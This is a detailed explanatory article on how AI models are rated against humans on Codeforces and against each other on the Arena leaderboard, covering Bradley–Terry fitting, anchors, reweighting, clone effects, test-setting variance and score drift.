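OGS claimed that its ranks matched those of the two federations well only at low dan level. Weaker players would generally rank higher on OGS than in either federation. OGS kept this difference because it thought the handicap results justified it.

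The link between OGS and European ratings also went out of date quickly. OGS planned its change for 28 January 2021. In April the European federation recalculated its ratings, which raised players around 1 dan by 60 to 100 points, or 0.6 to 1 rank, with no change in their strength. If the projected gap of 0.7 stones was right in January, it had almost disappeared by the end of April without any change on the server.

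OGS had a similar problem within its own site. It calculated ratings for each board size and playing speed independently, so a player's rating on the small board was a poor guide to their overall rating. It now uses the opponent's overall rating when it updates a rating for one board size or speed. Everyone has an overall rating, so this gradually brings the separate ratings onto one scale.

### Placing an AI model among human programmers

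AI developers often report a rating from Codeforces, a website where people compete to solve programming problems. Contestants rank higher if they solve more problems, solve them faster and make fewer failed submissions. The site's rating system uses the same logistic curve as chess to predict which of two contestants will rank higher.

A model usually gets its rating without entering a live contest. The developer gives it the problems afterwards, works out where it would have finished, and looks for the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish there. If the human contestants have ratings r₁, r₂ and so on, and the model comes in place m, its rating r is the solution of

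m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Each term is the chance that one contestant finishes ahead of the model. If 100 people enter, all rated 1500, and the model comes tenth, its rating is 1882. First place would give it 2298, but first place among 1,000 people, also rated 1500, would give it 2700. The rating for a top finish therefore depends heavily on how many people entered.

The human ratings stay fixed, so the model has no effect on the scale. One contest links the model to the human pool by comparing it with hundreds or thousands of people, but all these comparisons depend on the same few solutions. If the model solves one more problem, it may overtake several hundred people at once, so a thousand contestants provide much less information than a thousand separate games.

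Developers also apply the method differently. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) tested its o3 model on 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, counting a problem as solved if any of up to ten submissions passed. Because a model can work on every problem at the same time, OpenAI ignored o3's real speed. For each problem o3 solved, it received the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI then chose the rating that made o3's finishing places most likely, which was 2724, higher than the ratings of 99.8 percent of active contestants.

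*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a test with 40 contests from January to July 2025 and up to eight submissions per problem. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) estimates a model's rating from the problems it solves and fails rather than from finishing places. The method uses each problem's Codeforces difficulty, which is the rating at which a contestant has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and a prior assumption about likely ratings. Without the prior, a model that solved every problem would get an infinitely high rating.

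Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement gives the model a rating of 3455. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*, the company calculated this from a single attempt at each of 222 problems with difficulty ratings above 1500. The rating is 731 points above o3's. The newer model is surely much stronger, but the two ratings come from different problems, attempt limits and calculations, so the gap can't be converted into a win probability as it could for two chess players.

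A model's rating also depends on the software around it. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model trained further on programming, had a rating of 1807 by itself. When OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public tests, the rating rose to 2092, and with a full procedure for choosing among many candidates it reached 2214. *Solvita* (2026) reports a similar effect for three stronger models, which scored between 2700 and 2850 alone and at least 3000 inside an agent system.

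### How far the test settings move the score

DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its R1 model and later 1530 for the same version. This prompted Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) to measure, in *When Elo Lies*, how much such ratings depend on how the test is run.

They collected 37 contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems. Codeforces doesn't publish its full tests, so they had a language model write test inputs and used the official solutions to find the correct outputs. This gave them 13,691 test cases. They evaluated five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235b, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4 Mini. The main experiments used eight contests, two from each of Codeforces's four divisions, of which Division 1 is the hardest.

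The order of submissions can affect a model's result. If a model writes three programs for a problem and only one works, submitting that one first avoids any penalty, while submitting it last incurs penalties for two failed attempts. For Qwen3, the difference between the best and worst order reached 394 points in one contest. The maximum difference was 320 points for o4 Mini and 236 for DeepSeek.

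These are extreme cases. For DeepSeek, the average difference was only 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. A tester can also fix the problem easily by averaging the penalty over all possible orders. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses expected penalties.

The choice of contests produced the largest differences. DeepSeek averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a gap of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 averaged 2389 in Division 1 and 1501 in Division 4. Models get lower ratings on the easier Division 4 problems because that division is for weaker contestants, and even a very good place in a weak field can correspond to a modest rating.

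Zheng and colleagues attribute these gaps to difficulty, but each average comes from only two contests. MiniMax-M2's two Division 1 scores had a standard deviation of 1,352 points, so they were at least 1,900 points apart. With so much variation within a division, two contests are too few to tell how much of a gap between divisions comes from difficulty and how much from luck.

Finally, they ran every model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832, 1503 and 1483 across runs, a range of 349 points. The range was 215 points for DeepSeek and only 29 for Kimi K2. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek solved a single problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for those two runs differed by 1,348 points.

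Eight contests are too few to rate a model whose result can depend on one problem. Zheng and colleagues recommend using a fixed set of contests and a fixed submission order, reporting both, and running each model several times. The scores they report may be somewhat too high, because a wrong program could pass the generated tests.

### What a human-equivalent rating means

OpenAI's rating of 2724 for o3 supports only the claim that, in those 12 contests and with ten submissions per problem, o3 would have finished about as high as people with that rating. OpenAI confirmed that its method recovered the known ratings of human contestants, so the calculation seems sound.

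In this comparison, o3 worked under different conditions from humans. It generated 1,162 programs for each problem, and a scoring system chose which ones to submit. For one problem with a difficulty of 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, but the first one submitted was among them.

It also doesn't mean that o3 had the same strengths and weaknesses as a person rated 2724. By the Elo curve, such a person should solve a 2000-rated problem about 98 percent of the time and a 2900-rated one about 27 percent of the time. o3 failed one 2000-rated problem, on which only one of its 1,162 programs was correct. On a 2900-rated problem, 690 of its programs were correct. People have uneven skills too, but a problem's difficulty rating reflects how hard it is for people, and different problems may be hard for a model.

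The human scale may itself be drifting. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that Codeforces contests are unsupervised and that the site doesn't enforce any restriction on AI help. In a study of 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025, he found that newer users increasingly practised in a way that suggests AI use, solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. He could not observe AI use directly, and the timing of the change did not closely match the release of ChatGPT or the earlier coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

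If contestants get AI help during contests, a rating of 2000 may now reflect the performance of a person using a model. If the help improved everyone equally, their ratings would stay the same, but an unchanged model would get a lower rating on new contests than on old ones. Contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person would give a cleaner comparison, but far fewer people enter them.

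Once a system finishes ahead of everyone, its place also cannot show how much stronger it is than the field. In 2026 an AI system competed live at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, with the same time limits and internet restrictions as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 points, while the best human scored 498.27, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). An even stronger system would also have come first, so a rating based on finishing places would give both systems the same number.

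## How do AI arenas compute scores, and which drift does that remove?

A Codeforces rating compares an AI model with human contestants. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, the models compete only with one another. The research group LMSYS launched the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's main leaderboard, Text Arena, listed 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes. Arena (2026) gave the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up.

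### From a prompt to a counted vote

A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count. Visitors can also choose two models to compare, but those votes don't affect the leaderboard.

Users can continue the conversation after a vote. The site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, about 70 percent of votes were the first in their conversation, and one conversation had 118 votes. All the votes count, although 118 votes from one conversation provide less independent information than 118 from different people.

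Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. It keeps only a limited number of votes for the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering (less than 4 percent) and votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

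### Why the site gave up sequential Elo

At first the site updated its ratings one vote at a time, as chess federations do after each game or tournament, so the ratings depended heavily on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 20, and each wins ten of their twenty battles. If A wins the first ten and loses the last ten, A finishes at 966 and B at 1034. With the order reversed, A finishes at 1034 and B at 966.

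Giving recent results more weight suits chess players who are improving, but the order of results carries no information about the strength of a *frozen model*, one whose version does not change. LMSYS tried to find a K-factor that kept ratings stable but still let new models rise quickly. It then settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and combining the resulting ratings.

In December 2023, Chatbot Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model, fitted to all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update explains that the site had its whole history of votes in one place, so it didn't need a method that works from the latest ratings alone, and that most of its models were static. An older LMArena FAQ still described the method as Elo with incremental updates after the switch.

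The switch forced LMSYS to decide what counted as one model. It had been combining the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When LMSYS rated them separately, the March version got 1201 and the June version 1152, which gives the March version an expected score of 57 percent against the June one.

People may really have preferred the older version. But the site had retired it at the end of June, so its votes came from earlier users and none compared it with the newer models. LMSYS therefore brought it back. It was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, which makes a change in the users a less likely explanation.

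### The fit

The current software is an open-source Python package, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announcement describes as the code behind all of the site's leaderboards. It fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximising

Σ w × [S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E)]

The sum runs over all battles. S and E are the first model's actual and expected scores, with a tie counting as half a win, and w is the battle's weight. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same treatment of ties in another form, counting each win or loss as two matches and each tie as one win and one loss.

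Arena's *style control*, which LMSYS (2024) introduced, adds terms to the log-odds for the length of an answer and for its headers, bold text and lists. If voters favour long answers, the fit attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model. A style-controlled score therefore estimates how well a model would do against an opponent that writes in the same style, and it can differ from the ordinary score computed from the same votes.

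### Reweighting

Some pairs of models meet far more often than others. Suppose A scores 60 percent against B and 80 percent against C, and many other battles keep B and C at the same rating. If A meets B 9,000 times and C 1,000 times, it averages 62 percent, so its rating is 85 points above theirs. Weighting both opponents equally raises the average to 70 percent and the gap to 147 points.

Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear. In the example, this increases A's lead from 85 points to 147. It also makes the scores noisier, because rarer battles now count for more. Arena reported wider intervals and more ties in the rankings as a result.

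If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, enough votes would give the right scores without reweighting. In the example the model is wrong, because no single score for A fits both results, so A's score depends on how much each opponent counts. Reweighting stops the score from depending on how often Arena drew each pair, but the score still depends on which opponents are in the pool. Arena therefore overstates the effect of reweighting when it claims on its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs.

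### From log-odds to points

The last step is to turn the fitted strengths into numbers that look like chess ratings. Huang and colleagues give the formula as

score = 400 × strength + 1000 + shift

An Arena post on extensions of the method calls the first two steps "purely cosmetic". Both descriptions are easy to misread because the 400 applies to base-10 logarithms, so one unit of natural log-odds is worth about 174 points, as in chess.

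The published margins of error confirm this. A model with n votes against equally strong opponents and no ties should have a 95 percent margin of about 681/√n points if the unit is 174, and 1568/√n if it is 400. The first two rows below come from the Japanese-language table in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), and the others from Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), a copy of the overall table from February 2026.

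| Votes | Published margin | Expected, 174 per unit | Expected, 400 per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 209 | ±45 | ±47 | ±108 |
| 1,552 | ±18 | ±17 | ±40 |
| 3,679 | ±10 | ±11 | ±26 |
| 35,513 | ±4 | ±4 | ±8 |

So Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead in November 2026 corresponds to an expected score of 51 percent against the runner-up.

Arena used to estimate these margins by resampling the votes many times and refitting the model each time. Since July 2025 it has calculated them with a formula, which gives nearly the same results much faster.

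Arena also uses these intervals to give each model a *rank spread*, the best and worst rank it could plausibly have. Under the rule in Arena's announcement, a model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In February 2026 the top two models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had scores of 1505±10 and 1503±9. Their intervals overlapped, so each could have been first or second. Gemini 3 Pro's interval, 1486±4, overlapped with neither theirs nor that of the model below, so its best and worst ranks were both third.

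The order of models with very close scores can depend on a handful of votes. Huang and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case by searching for the most influential votes, and found that removing 0.003 percent of all votes, or one or two in 50,000, could change the top model.

The margins cover only random variation in the votes. If voters' tastes or Arena's method changed, a score of 1486±4 could move by more than four points even if the margin was correct.

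### What fixes the level

As with any batch fit, Arena has to set the overall level of the scores itself. Suppose three models score 900, 1000 and 1100, and the rule is that the average must be 1000. If a new model is 200 points better than the best of them, placing it at 1300 would raise the average to 1075, so all four scores have to drop by 75 points. If the rule instead holds the weakest model at 900, no score has to change.

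| Model | Before | After, average held at 1000 | After, weakest held at 900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 900 | 825 | 900 |
| Middle | 1000 | 925 | 1000 |
| Best | 1100 | 1025 | 1100 |
| Newcomer | – | 1225 | 1300 |

Both rules give the same forecasts. But under the first rule, the middle model would lose 75 points, although it hadn't changed and had lost no battles it was expected to win. Removing a model can have the same effect. If the weakest of the original three left, an average-based rule would lower the other two to 950 and 1050.

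In a pool of 427 models, adding one that is 250 points better than average would lower every score by 0.6 points, while adding a hundred of them would lower every score by 47.

Arena avoids this with an *anchor*, a model held at a fixed score. According to *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the anchor is Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B, whose score stays at 1114 whenever LMArena recalculates the leaderboard. Huang and colleagues report the same value.

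It is less certain that this is still the rule. Arena says it has logged every change to its leaderboard method since July 2025, and the entries up to 26 October 2026 mention no new anchor. Mixtral 8x7B was still on the list in November 2026, in 360th place. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning had 1503 points in February and 1496 in November, so the scale had not jumped in between. The model would have lost far more points if Arena had started centring the scores on 1000. But Arena could have replaced Mixtral with another anchor, set to match the old scale, without causing a jump.

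The category leaderboards may also use a different reference from the overall leaderboard. In the software category, Arena (2026) gave Gemini 4 Carbon 1,549 points, 22 more than its overall score. If Mixtral's score is 1,114 in both tables, Gemini's lead over Mixtral is 22 points larger in software. Otherwise, we can't conclude anything from the difference alone.

Anyone who runs Arena's code has to make the same choice. The example in the *Arena-Rank* announcement uses a dataset from July 2025 and sets no anchor. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1061. The 63-point gap means the same as it would on the website, an expected score of 59 percent, but the 1124 itself isn't on the same scale as the website's scores. Comparing it with Mixtral's 1114 would make Gemini 2.5 Pro look only ten points better than a model that ranked 265 places below it in November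 2026.

### Which causes of drift disappear

Many causes of drift in chess and Go ratings come from updating the ratings one step at a time. Fitting ratings to the whole record of results removes these causes, but not all the others.

| Cause of drift | With sequential Elo | With a fit to all votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of results | Changes the final ratings | No effect |
| Wrong first rating | Opponents gain or lose points | No first rating exists |
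| Players leaving with their points | Can lower the average | No points to take away |
| Improving players | Take points from opponents | No effect if models are frozen |
| One number can't describe every matchup | Ratings depend on opponents | Scores still depend on opponents |
| Choice of overall level | Depends on first ratings | Depends on the anchor or average |
| Changing voters and prompts | Ratings gradually follow | Old and new votes are mixed |

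Arena's scores don't drift through points passing between players, because its models don't exchange points. A new model has no rating until Arena fits one to its battles. If the model is 300 points better than average, its score shows that directly, without taking points from its opponents. Arena also keeps a retired model's battles in the calculation. In August 2025 it explained that battles with unlisted models help estimate the strengths of the listed ones, and added those battles to its published vote counts.

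AI models as a group improve much faster than chess players, mostly because new models replace old ones. The average score of the top five on Text Arena has risen from just over 1000 in May 2023 to nearly 1500, according to Arena's description of its leaderboard archive. If ratings had been updated after each game and every newcomer had started at 1000, the pool's average would have stayed near 1000, and the older models' ratings would have fallen as stronger ones arrived.

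All this assumes that the models are frozen. LMSYS warned in 2023 that companies can change the models they host without notice, and said it tried to use fixed versions where possible. Suppose a hosted model scores 60 percent against average opponents, then a silent update reduces this to 50 percent. After equal numbers of battles before and after the update, the fit uses the combined score of 55 percent and puts the model 35 points above average, although its current strength is average. A sequential rating would have fallen nearly to the average by then, so the old method would be more accurate in this case.

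Even with fixed weights, a model can behave differently depending on which service runs it. Arena had been testing two image models through the hosting company fal.ai, but in August 2026 it replaced their scores with scores from the developer's own service. It had earlier listed versions of another image model, Seedream 4, under separate names because they ran on different platforms.

Changing voters cause a similar problem. According to the Arena post on extensions, a sequential score adapts when the incoming votes change, while a batch score does not. A batch score is fitted to the whole record, so it averages voters' preferences over time.

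### Who gets listed, matched and retired

Arena's rules determine which models are in the pool and how much evidence it has about each. A listed model must be open to the public worldwide, through downloadable weights, a public programming interface or a public service such as ChatGPT. It needs at least 1,000 votes and usually gets more. The developer must then keep the interface available for 30 days, or Arena removes the model. The developer can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

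A developer can get an earlier score only by letting people chat with the unreleased model on Arena. It can do this if it publicly promises a full release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical.

Developers can also test unreleased models under codenames, including several variants at once, and see the results privately. This brings back the problem of wrong first ratings, because a developer who releases the highest-scoring variant is partly choosing the luckiest one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, argued that this could add 100 points or more. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

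The size of LMArena's estimate is plausible. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would be expected to score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, it would be expected to score 25 points too high. Luck alone would add 100 points only if each variant had about 60 votes.

The excess also shrinks after release. If a model has 3,000 votes from testing and gets 27,000 new ones, an excess of 14 points falls to about 1.4. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as "preliminary" until a model has enough new votes.

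Arena usually gives every public model the same chance of selection for each battle, but it allows exceptions. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an April version of the policy, mentioned drawing new and leading models more often. The later version still allows exceptions but omits that example. At least one model in every battle must be public, and both must be public in at least 20 percent of battles.

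Arena may retire a model from battles when the public can no longer use it, when a newer version exists, or when several companies offer cheaper models that also score higher. It keeps a public list of retired models. Retirement takes no points from other models, but a retired model never battles models added later, so the fit has to compare them through other models.

### Changes of method

The website can also move scores by changing its own calculations. The table lists the main changes from the changelog that could do this.

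| Date | Change | Effect Arena reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and attempts to identify models | Filters remove about 10% and under 4% of votes |
| 23 July 2025 | New reweighting and interval formula | Wider intervals, more ties |
| 17 September 2025 | Filter for anomalous voters | No size given |
| 16 October 2025 | Narrower coding category, including for old votes | No size given |
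| 13 January 2026 | More consistent filtering of all votes | Minimal changes in rank |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from converted direct chats added | Scores may shift slightly |
| 12 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 limited to votes from 1 July on four leaderboards | No size given |
| 30 September and 12 October 2026 | Two Agent Arena measures redefined | Many models shifted after the second change |

None of these entries gives a change in points, but a rough calculation shows how much a filter can matter. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on the tenth of its votes that a filter removes and 50 percent on the rest. Removing those votes lowers its overall score from 52 to 50 percent and its rating by about 14 points. If the removed votes resembled the others, its rating would hardly change.

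In March 2026, Arena began turning 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. It found that voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the fit for text, vision, search and documents.

Random placement should largely even out an advantage for the left-hand model. The second bias is more dangerous because it would help companies whose models people already choose for ordinary chats. If it added 0.1 to a model's log-odds of winning, the model would have a 17-point advantage in the battles affected. The correction removes this advantage only if it is about the same for every company.

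A new interface can change scores even if the formula stays the same. Arena's current design, officially launched on 27 May 2025, lets users keep voting within a conversation. LMArena found that counting all votes, instead of only first votes, lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model, so part of the change depended on which model's answers they had to continue from.

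The autumn 2026 changes affected Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out longer tasks with tools. Its rankings are based on behaviour during the task as well as votes. Its steerability score used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The new version covers every turn that can be judged.

The other revised measure, for command-line errors, used to count the turns a model needed to recover from an error and now counts errors per command. A model that rarely makes errors but recovers slowly could therefore rise on 12 October without behaving any differently.

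## Do arena scores change when other models enter or leave?

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 percent of their battles, which puts A 70 points ahead. A third model, D, then joins the pool and beats A 70 percent of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, D's odds against B equal its odds against A multiplied by A's odds against B. That gives 3.5 to 1, so D beats B 78 percent of the time. A fit to all three pairs still puts A 70 points ahead of B.

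With real votes and 1,000 battles per pair, A's estimated lead over B would typically change by about 6 points when D arrives, and would be as likely to grow as to shrink. The standard error of that lead is 11 points from the direct battles alone, and falls to 9.5 with D included because A and B both play D. So if the Bradley–Terry model is right, newcomers change the estimated gaps between other models only by chance, and on average make those estimates more accurate.

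### A newcomer that breaks the pattern

Now suppose the newcomer is C, which wins half its battles against A but loses 70 percent of its battles against B. No set of three scores fits these results, because the scores would have to put A above B, B above C, and C level with A.

When every pair has the same number of battles, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks models by their total scores. A gets 0.6 against B and 0.5 against C, for a total of 1.1. B gets 0.4 against A and 0.7 against C, also a total of 1.1. Their ratings are therefore equal, and A has lost its 70-point lead even though it still beats B 60 percent of the time.

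Adding a near-copy of C makes A's position worse. If the copy gets the same results as C against A and B and splits its games evenly with C, A's total rises to 1.6, but B's rises to 1.8.

| Models in the pool | Leader |
| --- | --- |
| A and B | A by 70 points |
| A, B and C | Level |
| A, B, C and one near-copy of C | B by 36 points |
| A, B, C and nine near-copies of C | B by 109 points |

With more and more copies, B's lead would approach 147 points, the gap implied by the results against C alone.

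Arena's reweighting doesn't prevent this. Suppose A and B meet nine times as often as either of them meets C. An unweighted fit then puts A 59 points ahead of B, because most of the data comes from battles between the two. Reweighting counts all three pairs equally and gives A and B equal scores again. But it also gives every near-copy as much weight as any other model, however few battles it has been in.

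In voting theory, a rule is "independent of clones" if adding a near-copy of one candidate can't change the order of the others. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings are vulnerable to such redundant entrants. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) cites a result by Zhang and Hardt that adding irrelevant models can also change the order in benchmarks that combine rankings from several tasks.

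Average win rates are easier to distort than Bradley–Terry scores. A developer can raise a model's average by adding many slightly weaker models to the pool, according to earlier work that Huang and colleagues describe. A Bradley–Terry fit corrects for the strength of opponents, so adding weaker models raises a score only to the extent that the results depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

The three-model example is also extreme because the pool is so small. If A and B were in a pool of 100 models, and the other results fitted a 70-point lead for A over B, adding C would reduce that lead by about 2 points. Adding C and nine near-copies of it would reduce the lead by about 19 points.

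### Voters who want different things

Results can break the pattern even if every voter is consistent. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with six models and two groups of users. One group, 60 percent of users, ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 percent rank them in the opposite order.

In battles between any two of these models, the one earlier in the alphabet then wins 60 percent of the time. Model a, for example, beats both b and f 60 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because it requires a to beat f more often than it beats b.

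With equal numbers of battles, the fit puts model a 24 points ahead of b and 118 points ahead of f. These leads would change if other models left and took their votes with them, even if no voter changed their mind. If b, c, d and e left, a's lead over f would shrink to 70 points. If c, d, e and f left instead, a's lead over b would grow to 70 points.

Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second group of users with quite different tastes who produce exactly the same win rates. Everyone's favourite in that group is a, b or c, whereas 40 percent of users in the first group like f best and would dislike every model in the top three. Battle results alone are therefore not enough to tell which kind of users a leaderboard has.

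### Predicted and observed win rates

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits about 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, they compared the log-odds in the pair's own battles with the log-odds implied by the results against those opponents. The two figures come from separate votes, so they can differ.

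For unrelated models, the results of direct battles very closely matched what shared opponents implied, with log-odds 0.99 times as large on average. In the imaginary electorate with two opposite groups, that ratio would be 0.8.

Related models didn't fit as well. The ratio was 1.10 for models from the same company, 1.23 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.28 for different versions of one model. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their 7,797 battles with a winner, which corresponds to a gap of 105 points. Their results against other models implied 60.3 percent, or 73 points.

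This is probably because near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better model wins on those more reliably. Between unrelated models, the voter's taste matters more.

The size of this effect depends on how one treats ties, which are more common between related models. When Bakshi and colleagues left ties out and fitted all the scores together, votes between versions of a model were 1.37 times as decisive as those between unrelated models. When they counted ties as half a win, as Arena does, the figure fell to 1.19. Newer data from April to July 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, but the estimates for each kind of relation were much less certain because there were only 135,634 votes.

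Errors for individual pairs can also cancel out and leave an average close to 1. In the 2023–2024 data, the variance of pairs' results around the Bradley–Terry predictions was 1.71 times what chance would produce. With about 430 votes per pair on average, this excess implies that a typical pair's true win rate was roughly 2 percentage points, or about 14 rating points, away from the prediction.

If an ordinary newcomer's results against A and B are each off by 14 points in unrelated ways, the gap between A and B estimated from those results will typically differ by about 20 points from the gap estimated from the other models' results. In a pool of 100, that moves the fitted gap by only roughly 0.2 points.

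Many newcomers with the same quirk could still have a noticeable effect. If results against 100 of the 427 models on Text Arena favoured B over A by 20 points more than results against the others did, the gap between A and B would change by about 5 points. Companies often train their models in similar ways, so shared quirks are plausible.

Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a version with a few extra parameters for related models. This roughly halved the error in the odds between those models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model's new version beats its old one. Plain scores implied a 55 percent chance that yi-large-preview would beat yi-large, but it won 65 percent of their 229 decisive battles.

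### Is a point worth the same at the top and the bottom?

A 50-point lead on Arena means an expected score of 57 percent anywhere in the table. The old European Go formula gave the wrong odds because the federation had fixed the curve in advance, whereas Arena calculates the gaps between models from the votes. If people find the best models hard to tell apart, those models get similar scores, and a given gap still means the same odds.

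But the gaps may not add up. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, then A should score 64 percent against C. If A actually scored only 60 percent, no set of ratings could match all three results, and the fit would overstate leads between distant models and understate leads between neighbours.

The Arena data show a slight sign of this. Among the fifth of unrelated pairs with the smallest gaps, direct results were 1.08 times as decisive as results against shared opponents implied, so a 20-point gap there behaves like one of nearly 22 points. This error is tiny compared with the one in Go.

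The models in each of these pairs are close to each other, but the pairs can be anywhere in the table. Testing whether points near the top are worth the same as points near the bottom would require repeating the comparison separately for, say, the top and bottom thirds of the leaderboard. It would also help to use recent votes, since the best models of 2024 are now far down the list.

### When every score moves together

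A model's score can change even if its lead over every other model stays the same. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, had language models debate the answers to 50 exam questions. Each of 11 models debated every other model 100 times, defending the correct answer in half the debates and attacking it in the rest. GPT-4o judged all 5,500 debates.

Cao and Zhao then added a twelfth model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on the exam questions. When they refitted the Bradley–Terry scores, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 1963 to 1981. They saw this as a drastic shift and a reason not to use Bradley–Terry scores for their benchmark.

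But all 11 original models rose, by between 18 and 28 points, and their order stayed the same. The average score stayed at 1500 and the newcomer scored only 1244, so the other models had to rise by about 23 points on average. If Cao and Zhao had held the weakest original model, Mistral 7B, at 1015, DeepSeek would have fallen by 6 points instead of rising by 18.

| Model | Before | After | After, with Mistral 7B held at 1015 |
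| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1963 | 1981 | 1957 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1881 | 1904 | 1880 |
| GPT-4o | 1637 | 1660 | 1636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1243 | 1271 | 1247 |
| Mistral 7B | 1015 | 1039 | 1015 |

The last column shows the real changes, which are small. DeepSeek fell slightly because it won 84 percent of its debates against the newcomer, when the scores implied about 86 percent. A point here also represents a smaller difference in strength than a point on Arena. DeepSeek's 759 wins in 1,000 debates fit its score only if one unit of log-odds equals 400 points, compared with 174 on Arena, so 6 points here are equivalent to fewer than 3 there.

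Cao and Zhao chose TrueSkill instead, a Bayesian method that also estimates how uncertain each rating is. With TrueSkill, DeepSeek's rating fell only from 492.0 to 489.4 when the newcomer was added. However, TrueSkill's ratings spanned 210 points from top to bottom, compared with 948 for Bradley–Terry. TrueSkill kept the overall level steadier, but DeepSeek fell further relative to the other ten original models, by 1.3 percent of the range compared with 0.6 percent under Bradley–Terry.

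Arena's anchor prevents this kind of shift, but the level can still move if new votes change the anchor's estimated strength relative to the other models. If that estimate falls by 5 points relative to every other model, the anchor's score stays fixed and all the other scores rise by 5.

### When a model retires

Arena keeps a retired model's votes, so retiring a model doesn't immediately change any scores. It can affect later scores, because the retired model is no longer tested against the same opponents and prompts as the other models.

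*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beats model D 90 percent of the time on the first task but only 20 percent on the second. Most prompts in the first 1,000 battles were of the first kind, but the second kind gradually became the majority over the next 1,000.

When all four models took part throughout, the fitted scores reflected their results on both tasks. When D retired halfway, the order of the models was completely different, with B and C too high and A and D too low.

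B and D illustrate the reason. If each half contained only one kind of task and they met equally often in both, B would score 55 percent against D overall and lead by 35 points. If D retired after the first half, only B's 90 percent score from that half would count, and its lead would be 382 points. The other models' scores would then have to adjust to this much larger gap.

The simulation shows that retirement can change a ranking, but not how often it does so on Arena. The critics chose win rates that reverse between the two tasks, and with only four models, each gap has a large effect on the rest. The distortion also occurs only if the prompts change. If D's results against the others had been the same throughout, its retirement would only have made its score less precise.

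A second simulation used seven models with known strengths between 1000 and 1450. The fit ranked all seven correctly when 2,000 battles were spread over all the pairs, but it put the bottom four in the wrong order when the same number of battles covered only some of the pairs.

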